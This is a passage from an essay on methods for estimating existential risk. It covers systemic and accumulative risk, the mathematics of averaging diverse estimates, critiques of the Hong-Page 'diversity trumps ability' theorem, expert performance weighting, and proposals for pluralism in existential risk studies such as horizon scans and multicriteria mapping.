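Separate assessments can undervalue a shared remedy like this even if the hazards never coincide. Suppose each of the three carries a 0.01% risk of extinction through lost sunlight, and a food programme would halve it. The programme would remove 0.005 percentage points of risk if only asteroids were counted, but 0.015 if all three hazards were. Three committees that each assessed one hazard might therefore all reject a programme whose combined benefit would justify its cost.

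The classification also indicates whom to consult. Avin and colleagues note that before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. Seismologists and reactor engineers could have understood the earthquake and the plant perfectly and still missed that conflict of interest.

Avin and colleagues left the third step, failures of prevention, out of their table because it would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that spreads because nobody paid for enough veterinary surveillance calls for a different policy from one that escapes from a laboratory, and each of these has several possible causes. The table also counts scenarios without weighting them. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that helps against several hazards isn't automatically a priority, since that also depends on how likely the hazards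 are and on what the measure costs and achieves.

### Following the damage

Research on systemic risk is mostly about what happens after an initial shock. In March 2021 the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Nobody would have listed a stuck ship as a global hazard. The damage was so large because so many businesses depended on the same canal.

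Such connections help with small shocks but make large ones worse. Trade can bring food to a region whose harvest fails, but if a major exporter fails, the shortage reaches everyone who buys from it. A common illustration is a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but it also means that if one falls, they all do.

Researchers in this area also study "latent risk", which stays dormant until something else changes. Termination shock is one example, and the aftermath of a collapse is another. Survivors might be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Without industrial farming the population would shrink, and scattered groups might become too small to sustain themselves. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction without making the Earth uninhabitable.

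An assessor who took this seriously would look beyond the initial death toll. They would identify the ports, power grids and suppliers that many others depend on, trace how a failure might spread between them, and estimate the chance of recovery as well as the chance of survival.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction used similar ideas in a 2023 report. According to the blog post *What could go wrong?*, the office looked for "hazards with escalation potential", which could set off a chain of failures ending in global catastrophe if combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures. Its methods included a literature review and surveys of experts. A systemic study can therefore be as narrow as the people and publications it consults, just as a single-hazard study can.

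### Harms that add up

Some disasters may not begin with a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, many smaller harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's definition of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in total, and argues that the usual view overlooks gradual catastrophes.

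Liu and colleagues give examples of the smaller harms, which would not be extinction events themselves but could each make one harder to avoid. Automated propaganda, cyberattacks and unemployment might damage public trust so badly that countries could no longer cooperate against pandemics or climate change. AI surveillance could reveal where a rival keeps its nuclear weapons, which might tempt one side to strike first.

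To assess this kind of risk, someone would have to track harms for years and across many companies. Tests of individual models can't do this, because every new model could stay below its developer's thresholds while the combined effect of all of them kept growing.

Nobody knows where the critical threshold is. Without a rough estimate, almost any harm from AI could count as a step towards catastrophe, and an assessor could not tell dangerous trends from merely bad ones. Ord's definition may also exclude less than Kasirzadeh suggests, since even a slow decline could have a last moment when recovery was still possible.

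### The case for separate estimates

Ord does allow for indirect causes. He distinguishes direct risks from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one themselves. A war between great powers could be a risk factor if it led the two sides to rush to build dangerous weapons. He also estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from human-made risks that nobody has foreseen.

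Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody understands society well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors. They note that people usually count AI as a direct risk, although the account of how it would kill everyone is far from complete, and often dismiss climate change because they can't describe how it would kill the last survivors. This is a good objection to ranking hazards by how fully someone can describe them, but a weaker one to the distinction itself, which is useful even if some cases are hard to classify.

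Direct causes may well matter most for extinction in the strict sense. Failures in trade, finance or electricity spread through networks, and the people least connected to those networks would suffer least. A collapse that killed most city dwellers could leave herders and remote islanders alive. Killing them too would take something that reached everybody, such as a pathogen, a ruined climate or an enemy that hunted down survivors. Systemic research is therefore probably more useful for understanding the collapse of civilisation than for understanding extinction, unless collapse usually leads to extinction later. There is little evidence on whether it does, because no global industrial society has ever collapsed.

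Models of interacting hazards also need more numbers than anyone has. The six hazards in RAND's 2024 assessment form 15 pairs, or 57 combinations if groups of three or more are included. A modeller would have to estimate how likely each combination is and how many people it would kill, when good data are often lacking even for single hazards. The order of events can matter too, such as whether a famine starts before or during a pandemic. With so many uncertain inputs, a modeller could produce almost any total.

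A simple model is also easier for other people to check. Readers can examine Hellman's short chain of steps to nuclear war, while few could examine a large simulation of the world economy. But an assessor who adds up separate estimates is in effect guessing that combinations of hazards add nothing. A sensible compromise would be to estimate hazards separately and then add the few interactions that seem most likely to change the total.

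### Frameworks without estimates

None of these approaches has yet produced a probability of extinction. Liu and colleagues offer a formula without values, Avin and colleagues a table of scenarios, and Kasirzadeh a hypothesis about how AI risks might develop. Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2021 that the alternative frameworks had found little application and still left out the risks created by responses to hazards. They want researchers to ask how much an event would raise the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world at the time. That is a better question than whether climate change "is" an existential risk, but answering it requires a number, which they do not supply.

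For aerosol injection, for example, present evidence could support only part of an estimate. The geological record gives a rough frequency for eruptions, and climate models can simulate how fast the planet would warm after the aircraft stopped. Researchers would still have to judge how long the programme would stay grounded and how governments would behave in the meantime. The estimate would therefore rely on the same kind of guess as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, but divided into several smaller guesses that people could examine separately.

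The frameworks have been more useful for finding things to fix. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study how island nations might cope with a global catastrophe, found that New Zealand produces plenty of food but relies on road transport to distribute it, and has closed its only oil refinery. An assessor working through a list of hazards might not have checked for this weakness. A government can store more fuel without knowing which disaster will cut off its supply. But if it has to choose between storing fuel and preventing a pandemic, it needs a rough estimate of how much each would reduce the risk, which systemic research can't yet provide.

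## Would more varied assessors be more accurate?

Estimates of extinction risk depend on guesses, such as how many people would survive two disasters at once. If assessors all tend to make the same mistake, their guesses will tend to be wrong in the same way. Diversifying the field, as Cremer and Kemp urge, might therefore make its estimates more accurate as well as more representative. Some simple mathematics supports this, if the newcomers know something about the subject and make different errors from the current assessors.

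### What averaging can do

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2, and three people estimate it as 1, 5 and 6. Their average estimate is 4, which has a squared error of (4 − 2)² = 4. The individual squared errors are 1, 9 and 16, which average 8.67. The estimates' squared distances from their own mean are 9, 1 and 4, which average 4.67. This average is the variance of the estimates, and it is exactly the difference between 8.67 and 4.

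For any set of estimates, the squared error of the group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance from the group's average. Squaring these sums produces cross terms, which cancel when averaged across people because the distances above the group's average balance those below it.

The squared error of a group's average can therefore never be larger than the average squared error of its members. But the group can easily be less accurate than its best member. The person who said 1 was closer to the truth than the group, but nobody could have known that without knowing the answer.

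A more varied group is not necessarily more accurate, because changing the estimates usually changes both the variance and the average individual error, as Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. If the person who said 6 says 9 instead, the variance rises from 4.67 to 10.67, but the average individual error rises more, from 8.67 to 19.67, so the group's squared error goes from 4 to 9. If that person says 0, the variance is still 4.67, but the group's average is exactly right. The 0 is too low, but it helps because the group's average was too high.

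Romaniega quotes a lecture in which the social scientist Scott Page blames the "madness of crowds" on like-minded people who are all wrong. But a crowd with very different views can also be badly wrong if most of its members err in the same direction. Page is more careful in one of his books, where he says choosing the three most diverse people for a forecasting team makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

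Researchers can calculate the variance of extinction estimates, but they don't know the average error. The wide gap between the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament guarantees that their combined average is more accurate than the typical participant, but it doesn't show how close that average is to the truth.

### How many independent assessors?

Over many questions, the accuracy gained by combining assessors depends on how correlated their errors are. A panel of *n* equally accurate assessors is only as accurate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two assessors' errors.

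| Number of assessors | Worth, if *r* is 0.1 | Worth, if *r* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 |

Doubling the panel from 25 to 50 people barely improves its accuracy when the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.4. If errors average out to zero in the long run and each person's error has a variance of 1, the error in the average of *n* people's estimates has a variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. Adding people shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from the errors they share. The variance is 0.424 for 25 people and 0.412 for 50, a reduction of about 3%.

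Now suppose five outsiders join the original 25 instead. Their squared errors are twice as large on average, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 with one another but none with the insiders' errors. Averaging all 30 estimates equally lowers the total by about 24%, to 0.323. The five outsiders help far more than 25 additional insiders would, even though they are individually less accurate. But if their squared errors were ten times as large as the insiders', the total would be 0.439, and the panel would do slightly better without them.

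Several features of the field could raise *r*. People who start from the same survey or famous estimate will inherit any error in it. Shared training can give people the same blind spot, such as a habit of assessing hazards one at a time. Friends and colleagues learn which answers the others find reasonable, and may adjust their own before stating them. A funder can raise *r* without pressuring anyone, by supporting people whose views are already similar.

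All of these are plausible in a field that has relied on a few universities and donors, but none of them indicates whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.4. Nobody can calculate *r* from the forecasts alone, since people may agree because they share an error or because they have read the same good evidence. Astronomers who use the same crater counts will have correlated errors, but the errors may be small. If some of them ignored the craters, the group would be more varied but less accurate.

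### A search by many solvers

Averaging is relevant to estimating a risk, but identifying hazards is more like a search, in which one person's discovery can help everyone. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diversity helps people solve problems by letting them combine different tools, which can achieve more together than separately.

The best-known model of this is in Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their "problem solvers" are algorithms that look for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the point 1 ahead of its position, then 4 ahead, then 11 ahead, moving whenever it finds a higher value, and repeats this until none of the three steps leads to an improvement. The next solver starts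 from that point, and the group stops only when none of its members can find a higher value.

Hong and Page ranked every possible solver with steps of up to 12 and compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the group of the best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while the random group reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to resemble one another, so they got stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, which made more kinds of solver available, the random group's lead grew from about 2 points to 2.6.

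But the random solvers were almost as able as the best ones. In one typical run, the ten best scored 87.1 on average working alone, and the ten random ones scored 85.6. Even the worst solver in the entire pool scored 84.3. On extinction risk, the gap in ability between the best experts and a panel drawn at random from the public would be much larger.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It has four main assumptions:

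- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can find the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the current solution is not the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page's theorem is that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger random draw. They summarise their findings as "diversity trumps ability".

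### What the theorem proves

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson (2014) found that the theorem was false as published. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move back and forth between them without getting closer to the best one. Ruling out ties fixes this, but Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial.

She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If you throw the die 50 times, you will almost certainly get all six solvers, who by assumption always succeed together. If you instead throw it 10,000 times and pick the best 50 solvers, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the single best one, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins because the copies all get stuck in the same place. This comparison has little to do with hiring. Ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the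 same wall, but an employer chooses between different people, and 50 talented people can divide up the work.

Romaniega adds that the random group usually contains the best solver too. In effect, the theorem compares one imperfect solver with a team made up of that solver and others who can help it. He also proves a theorem with the opposite result. If solvers can disagree and just one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, a less diverse group of reliable solvers does better. He claims only that the choice of assumptions determines which group does better, not that his theorem describes society more accurately.

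A defender could reply that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises. Romaniega answers by comparing the theorem with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote among many independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Few people would guess that from the premises, but it is hardly surprising that a team that always succeeds beats a solver that sometimes fails.

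The simulation is harder to dismiss. Thompson reproduced it but found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that randomness was responsible for the result. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that later work refuted this by finding diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn rejects most of Thompson's criticisms but finds her discussion of randomisation valuable.

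Grim and colleagues ran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with groups of nine, and the random group beat the group of best solvers 97.6% of the time. They then questioned whether the "best" solvers were really skilled. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers used steps of 4 and 12, but on each of the next two, none used either. Because the values were random, success on one landscape was no guide to success on another. The "best" solvers were therefore mostly lucky, whereas real experts can usually repeat their success on similar problems.

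When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, skill on one landscape carried over to others, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. Which group did better also depended on how the members worked together and how many search methods were available. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability.

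On this account, the case for more varied assessors depends on the hazard. Someone who has calculated many asteroid orbits correctly will probably get the next one right, so it would be foolish to replace that person with a random scientist. But nobody knows whose past success will carry over to AI systems that do not exist yet, so relying on one kind of expert is riskier there.

### From solvers to citizens

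The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the theorem to defend democracy. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013), she argues that, other things being equal, "more is smarter", and that this favours choosing representatives at random. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can know whose way of thinking it will need. Including many different people makes it more likely that somebody will have the right idea.

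This reasoning does not depend on the theorem, which fits politics badly. Landemore has said that, under the theorem, a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega objects that this follows only because the model assumes that many Einsteins can do no better than one.

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark 2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. The theorem assumes that every solver fails from some starting point, which with two options can only mean staying with the worse one. But it also assumes that at least one solver moves away from the worse option. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a panel deciding whether to ban a kind of influenza experiment.

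Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises Landemore's argument for relying on an "oracle assumption", roughly that people can recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it. This assumption is the most serious problem for using the theorem to defend varied estimates of extinction risk. A solver in the theorem can tell when it has reached a higher point, but an assessor who has said 3% and hears somebody else say 0.4% cannot tell in this way which number is closer to the truth.

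People can sometimes recognise a hazard they had missed, however, as nearly all of David Manheim's infectious disease experts did with a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. The same applies to finding weaknesses, such as New Zealand's reliance on imported fuel. Variety therefore has a better claim to improve the list of dangers than to improve the probabilities attached to them. (People might also have a right to take part in decisions about these risks whether or not it makes anyone more accurate.)

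### Which differences count?

Hong and Page limit their results to "functional diversity", meaning differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. They distinguish this from "identity diversity", which covers demographic characteristics, cultural identity, ethnicity, training and expertise. Where identity affects how people think, a group more varied in identity may also be more varied in its methods. But they caution that such groups often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust, none of which their model includes.

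Neither the theorem nor the error formula shows that demographic variety alone improves an estimate. The share of men among the field's authors doesn't measure how closely their errors are correlated. A panel with equal numbers of men and women would share the same mistakes if they all based their estimates on one flawed survey. Two men of the same age might share fewer if one studied volcanoes and the other studied famines. Demographic variety should help most when it brings in knowledge the group lacks, for example from people who have managed food shortages in countries that import most of their grain.

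The theorem does not cover differences in values, because it assumes that everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same way. Someone who would welcome a billion quiet years on Earth and someone who would call them a catastrophe do not meet that condition. Including both as assessors could expose a hidden assumption in a definition of existential risk, but averaging their risk estimates would combine answers to different questions.

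### Groups tested on questions with answers

Forecasts that researchers can check provide better evidence than abstract models. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have proved accurate. Each expert answers test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. They score well if their ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time and are narrow enough to be informative. Experts who fall below a minimum standard get no weight.

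In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with a simple average in 33 professional studies. They set the weights using most of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. On a measure that combined accuracy and informativeness, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. The simple average was better calibrated, but it scored lower because its ranges were much wider. Cooke was testing his own method, but that result would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

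Performance weighting often gives influence to only a few experts, so its success is evidence against the idea that adding more people always helps. It doesn't show that variety is useless, because the weights are based on each expert's own record and don't measure whether two good experts make the same mistakes.

Experiments on independence give mixed results. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the number of certain crimes in Switzerland, and let some of them see others' answers before revising their own. The estimates moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group's average did not become much more accurate, so their agreement would have misled an outsider who took it as a sign of accuracy.

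Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that exchanging estimates made a group's average more accurate when everyone in the network had equal influence, because the people who were furthest off tended to revise the most. When one person had a central position, the average moved towards that person's view, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth. A field in which almost everyone reads Bostrom and Ord is probably more like the network with a central person.

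In a large tournament on world politics, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to teams and others to work alone, and the teams were more accurate. Sharing information probably makes teammates' errors more similar, but it can also make those errors small enough to compensate. Making assessors work separately therefore does not always improve accuracy. A sensible compromise is to record everyone's estimates before and after discussion, which shows how much of their agreement came before it.

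### Without an answer key

All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Questions about extinction have none, so nobody can measure how closely a panel's errors are correlated or set Cooke's weights directly. Organisers could use test questions about related events, such as laboratory accidents or progress in AI, but they would have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to extinction.

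There is little sign that more varied assessors would be more accurate. Forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risk, so giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would probably have changed the extinction estimates little. The public also scored poorly on short-term questions, which is a reason not to choose assessors at random.

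Some parts of an estimate are easier to test than others. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation of the risk from laboratory research, a varied panel could estimate how often accidents happen, and its organisers could use later records to check whether adding engineers or safety inspectors to a group of virologists made the average more accurate. In the example with 25 insiders and five outsiders, the outsiders improve the average as long as their squared errors are less than about nine times the insiders'. Nobody can check whether this holds for the calculation's assumption that one in 10,000 of the pandemics resulting from laboratory research would be an existential catastrophe.

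## How could researchers widen their methods?

Researchers can look for hazards in more places, compare policies without forcing agreement, and record why they disagree, though nobody can show in advance that a particular outsider would make an estimate of extinction risk more accurate. In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a four-day workshop on pluralism, the deliberate use of several methods, disciplines and sets of values. Eighteen participants then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), whose principal author was Gideon Futerman of Oxford.

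### What the signatories wanted

The signatories conceded that the field was not yet pluralistic enough. They wanted more work from neglected disciplines: political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology, sociology, and science and technology studies. They also wanted researchers to respect people not usually considered experts, and to create more opportunities outside the United States and northern Europe. They thought a few people and funders should no longer decide which approaches get support.

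The signatories gave several reasons for pluralism. Evidence about existential risk is too sparse to decisively favor any single approach, so trying several is a hedge. Disagreement can produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. Reducing risk is partly political, so broad coalitions are useful. Most people are also at least somewhat unsure which ethical theory is right. The signatories accepted that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

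Their views varied more than their geography. They included Anders Sandberg, who had run the 2008 survey with Bostrom, and Florian Jehn, who later counted the field's publications. Only one, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, represented an organisation focused on a region outside North America and Europe. Futerman admitted that the list was probably more homogeneous than he would have liked.

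Two of the signatories, SJ Beard and Matthijs Maas, had written *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) with Lalitha Sundaram. They asked how researchers should choose which risks to prioritise, and why extreme technological risks should come before other global problems. They also asked what approaches to these risks are possible, whether the field can be a coherent science, how it should influence the world, how diverse it is, and how its members should discuss these issues. They gave no definitive answers. The 2023 statement answers the question about diversity with a commitment, but mostly leaves open how to choose between risks. That choice becomes harder as more approaches compete for the same money.

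### "The tent has to stop somewhere"

When Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers found it too vague to disagree with. A commenter called Quinn wanted "whitelists and blacklists" of the approaches that deserve more attention and those that are rare for good reason. John Halstead, who has written about geoengineering and existential risk, argued that everyone already thinks some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, so a call for diversity has no content without criteria. He pointed out that the signatories would not want some views that are popular outside the West, such as hostility to gay people.

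Futerman agreed that "the tent has to stop somewhere". He would exclude racists, partly because they drive other people away, but expected the community to negotiate its other limits as it grew. He defended the vagueness as necessary to get people with different views to sign.

Halstead is more convincing than the signatories on politics and values, where they set no limits. His objection is weaker against their proposals on method, because they named six disciplines and Futerman added specific projects, such as studying the organisations that create the most risk, or mapping the causes of several hazards to find the best places to intervene. Futerman also guessed that researchers would have started considering a pause in advanced AI development much sooner if they had been discussing AI and geoengineering together. Nobody can check that guess, but the benefit is plausible, since a policy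 that is familiar in one field may be new in another.

Halstead also suspected that pluralism would in practice mean hiring by race or gender and making effective altruism more like other left-wing movements. Futerman replied that the statement was about the whole field, and suggested mentoring, wider advertising of jobs, and grants in more countries. When another reader asked how to attract conservatives, he proposed a political philosophy of risk reduction based on Edmund Burke's ideas.

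Another commenter, who seemed to know the Cambridge centre well, warned that some unorthodox groups promote themselves much more forcefully than others and crowd out the quieter ones. Inviting more kinds of people would not prevent this. Futerman's answer was to spread control over money, and he was personally open to a lottery among all proposals that met a minimum standard. Suppose 40 proposals meet it, 8 of them use methods the funders dislike, and there is money for 10. A panel might fund none of the 8, while a lottery would fund 2 on average.

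### Cold searches and hot ones

A lottery would change researchers' incentives to do unusual work. The philosopher Adrian Currie (2019) argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that the social organisation of science rewards "cold" searches, which methodically examine possibilities close to what people already believe. He thinks existential risks also require "hot" searches, which jump to distant possibilities, because these risks are complex and largely unprecedented.

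His example is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, but the next number would be 11 if the sequence is 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2 if it is the decimal digits of 359/2645. A cold search covers 9 and perhaps a few similar answers, while a hot search gives less weight to prior expectations and is more likely to reach the others.

Currie defines a community's creativity as how widely it is likely to search, so a community can be creative without creative individuals. Cautious specialists can search widely as a group if their starting points are very different. A volcanologist, an anthropologist and a historian of famine could widen the study of extinction even if each did fairly ordinary work. How much researchers communicate also affects their search. In a model by Kevin Zollman, scientists choose repeatedly between two options without knowing which is better. If they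 see fewer of one another's results, they are less likely to settle as a group on the worse option too early, but they may take longer to benefit from the better one.

Currie uses a case from palaeontology to show how a science can start to consider a wider range of hypotheses. For over a century, researchers divided dinosaurs into "bird-hipped" and "lizard-hipped" groups. In 2017 a new analysis produced a different family tree, and its critics found only very weak support for the old one. Nobody knew which tree was right, but palaeontologists could now consider hypotheses that the old division had ruled out.

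Incentives in existential risk studies also seem to discourage exploration. The infectious disease experts who discussed a billion deaths with David Manheim, for example, would not let him quote them. But Currie concedes that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Palaeontologists may find fossils that favour one tree over the other, whereas researchers on extinction often have no comparable way to find out that a bold idea was wrong. Extinction researchers therefore have more reason to explore than most scientists do, and a greater need for a way to filter the results.

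### From 96 issues to 15

Horizon scanning is an organised search for developments that could become important but have received little attention. Unlike a Delphi study with a fixed questionnaire, it can let the participants supply the topics. Dal Prá and colleagues ran one on global catastrophic risk in 2024. Jehn, who took part, describes it in *What could go wrong?*

The organisers asked a group of 32 scientists to submit global issues that they thought others were overlooking. The group submitted 96 issues, then narrowed these to the 15 that a majority considered most important. The themes in this table are not the scientists' own.

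| Theme | Issues on the final list |
|---|---|
| AI and weapons | AI in nuclear weapons systems, AI in a bioengineering arms race, autonomous weapons |
| Climate and environment | Mass displacement, a weaker ocean carbon sink, extreme heat, political radicalisation caused by ecological damage, termination shock |
| Knowledge and government | Poorer shared judgement of facts, AI that makes truth harder to recognise, surveillance states, governments less able to act |
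| Supply and infrastructure | Failures that spread through the food system, loss of major trade hubs, collisions between satellites |

The scan's 15 issues are very different from the risks the field usually lists. According to Jehn, a review of 31 books and 7 reports found that the risks mentioned most often were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and very large eruptions. Most of the scan's issues are ways existing problems could combine or spread, which is what research on systemic risk would lead one to look for.

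Not all of them had been overlooked, though. Avin and colleagues had included termination shock among their scenarios six years earlier. Two of the 15 issues, one on shared judgement and the other on AI and truth, are also nearly the same as each other. Selecting by majority works against the purpose of the exercise, because a danger that only two of the 32 scientists understand will probably be dropped.

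*Trouble on the horizon*, a guide to using such methods to anticipate the spread of invasive species, acknowledges that scans tend to follow current trends and produce unsurprising results. An earlier scan in that field missed both a global pandemic and the rise of AI, and it identified military conflict as an issue, but not in Europe. The guide suggests asking every participant for at least one "wild card", a highly improbable event that would have large effects. The organisers would have to judge wild cards separately, since most would lose a majority vote against more familiar issues. They could also publish every rejected issue with the reason, so that later researchers could reconsider it.

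Scenario exercises do not require a single list. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) used ParEvo, a method in which participants write alternative storylines in stages, to consider what their own field should achieve and how to judge its progress. Several storylines can continue side by side, so a minority's version of the future can remain in the exercise without winning a vote.

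### Longer lists and larger surveys

Widening the search can leave less effort for each risk. Jehn describes a 2024 study by Tähtinen and colleagues, who used 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts to list 153 possible crises, from uncontrolled AI to a lack of broadband. Those crises form 11,628 pairs, far more than anyone could study. But assessors can search widely and then narrow the results. The 2023 UN report on hazards that could escalate started with 302 and selected ten for closer attention.

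Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that studying different kinds of risk need not be zero-sum, partly because work on a technology's near-term effects may help people avoid longer-term dangers. This is true of ideas, but a grant spent on one project can't also fund another. The difference matters in one of their examples, a 2018 argument by Aicardi and colleagues that speculation about general AI was premature and distracted people from the problems of more specialised systems. AI's progress since then has weakened the claim that such speculation was premature. Publishing the argument took few resources and raised a legitimate concern, but a funder who had acted on it by ending research on advanced AI would have made a serious mistake. Researchers can therefore be more pluralist in what they publish than in where they put most of their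 money.

Some official surveys have reached far beyond the field's usual countries. For its first global risk report, the United Nations consulted more than 1,100 people from governments, business, civil society and universities in 136 countries, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The UN's *Global Risk Report* found that environmental risks came first in every region, led by climate change inaction and large-scale pollution. In existential risk studies, AI gets the most publications and donations. These rankings do not strictly conflict, since respondents judged each risk's importance to the world, and pollution can be very important without threatening to kill everyone. The agreement between regions suggests that surveying more countries does not necessarily produce different answers, at least to a question this broad.

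The European Commission's Delphi survey on 40 risks came closer to the subject of extinction. The experts rated three risks as potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters, and a loss of power by humans. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the survey also found risks missing from other lists, such as a lawless society caused by a failure to regulate technology.

Regional research can go deeper than a survey, but it needs people with the time to do it. Ulloa Ruiz translated the pluralism statement into Spanish, and Futerman says that Riesgos Catastróficos Globales starts from ethical assumptions that make existential risks hard to separate from global catastrophes. If so, the organisation contributes a different view of what to study as well as a different location. Futerman's best example of what money can do is the DEGREES initiative, which supports geoengineering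 research in developing countries. He says it has built the world's largest research team on the subject, and believes it cost less than a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Open Philanthropy helps fund it.

One reader of the statement objected that applicants from richer countries have usually had better training and can contribute sooner. Futerman partly agreed but replied that the field seldom recruits senior specialists either. It takes on inexperienced young people, mostly from the same places, who end up thinking alike. Paying an established agronomist in Kenya or Argentina to study a global food shock would address both the lack of experience and the narrow range of backgrounds.

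### Mapping a disagreement

Multicriteria mapping, developed by Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex, keeps participants' answers separate instead of combining them into one ranking, as surveys usually do. An interviewer asks each participant to compare a few policy options, and the participant can add others. Participants choose their own criteria and score every option twice on each criterion, once under pessimistic assumptions and once under optimistic ones, and explain the difference. Finally, they decide how much weight to give each criterion.

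In an invented example, a virologist and a laboratory safety inspector compare three ways to reduce the danger from influenza research. The virologist weights preventing deaths at 40% and protecting useful research at 60%. On a scale of 0 to 100, the virologist scores a ban at 60 to 80 for preventing deaths and 0 to 10 for protecting research. The ban's total therefore ranges from 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 0 = 24 to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38. The inspector cares about preventing deaths and about how easily officials can check compliance, and reaches very different totals.

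| | Ban on risky experiments | Stricter licences | Faster vaccine production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 24–38 | 52–76 | 66–96 |
| Safety inspector | 74–87 | 20–54 | 35–83 |
| Average of the midpoints | 56 | 51 | 70 |

The averages make a ban and stricter licences look about equally good, although neither person thinks so. The separate ranges show that vaccine production is the virologist's first choice and the inspector's second, and that under the inspector's most optimistic assumptions it does about as well as a ban. The two might therefore agree to start with vaccine production while they continue to argue about the ban. The written explanations would show what that argument is about. In the real dispute, they would have recorded Ron Fouchier's assumption that each safety measure reduces the risk at least tenfold, which others could then have checked.

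A map of this kind does not estimate the probability of extinction, and somebody still has to choose a policy. Participants who know how the organisers will use the results could exaggerate their scores. A map can also make weak claims look as well supported as strong ones, because a careless score takes up as much space as a careful one. Readers have to look at the reasons behind the scores, which takes much longer than reading an average.

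### Findings that are dangerous to share

Wide participation is harder to defend when the details could help someone build a weapon. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss Jo Husband's proposal to treat possible misuse as part of a scientist's ordinary responsibility, much like avoiding plagiarism. Researchers in every discipline would then have to consider whether what they publish could be misused, though they might need to recognise dangers outside their own specialism.

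Assessors can often discuss a danger openly without explaining how to cause it. *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 emerging issues in bioengineering, grouped by when each was likely to arrive. Policymakers and social scientists can debate such a list without seeing a laboratory protocol. If a risk estimate depends on secret details, a few people have to examine them in private, which brings back the small group that pluralists object to. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing those people from several disciplines and countries, and by letting them publish how far they disagreed.

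### Standards for different methods

Pluralists can give some methods more weight than others. Beard, who signed the statement, had earlier helped grade the methods behind published estimates, and rated abstract arguments about humanity's place in history very low for rigour. A field can keep such arguments in its literature while giving them little influence over policy.

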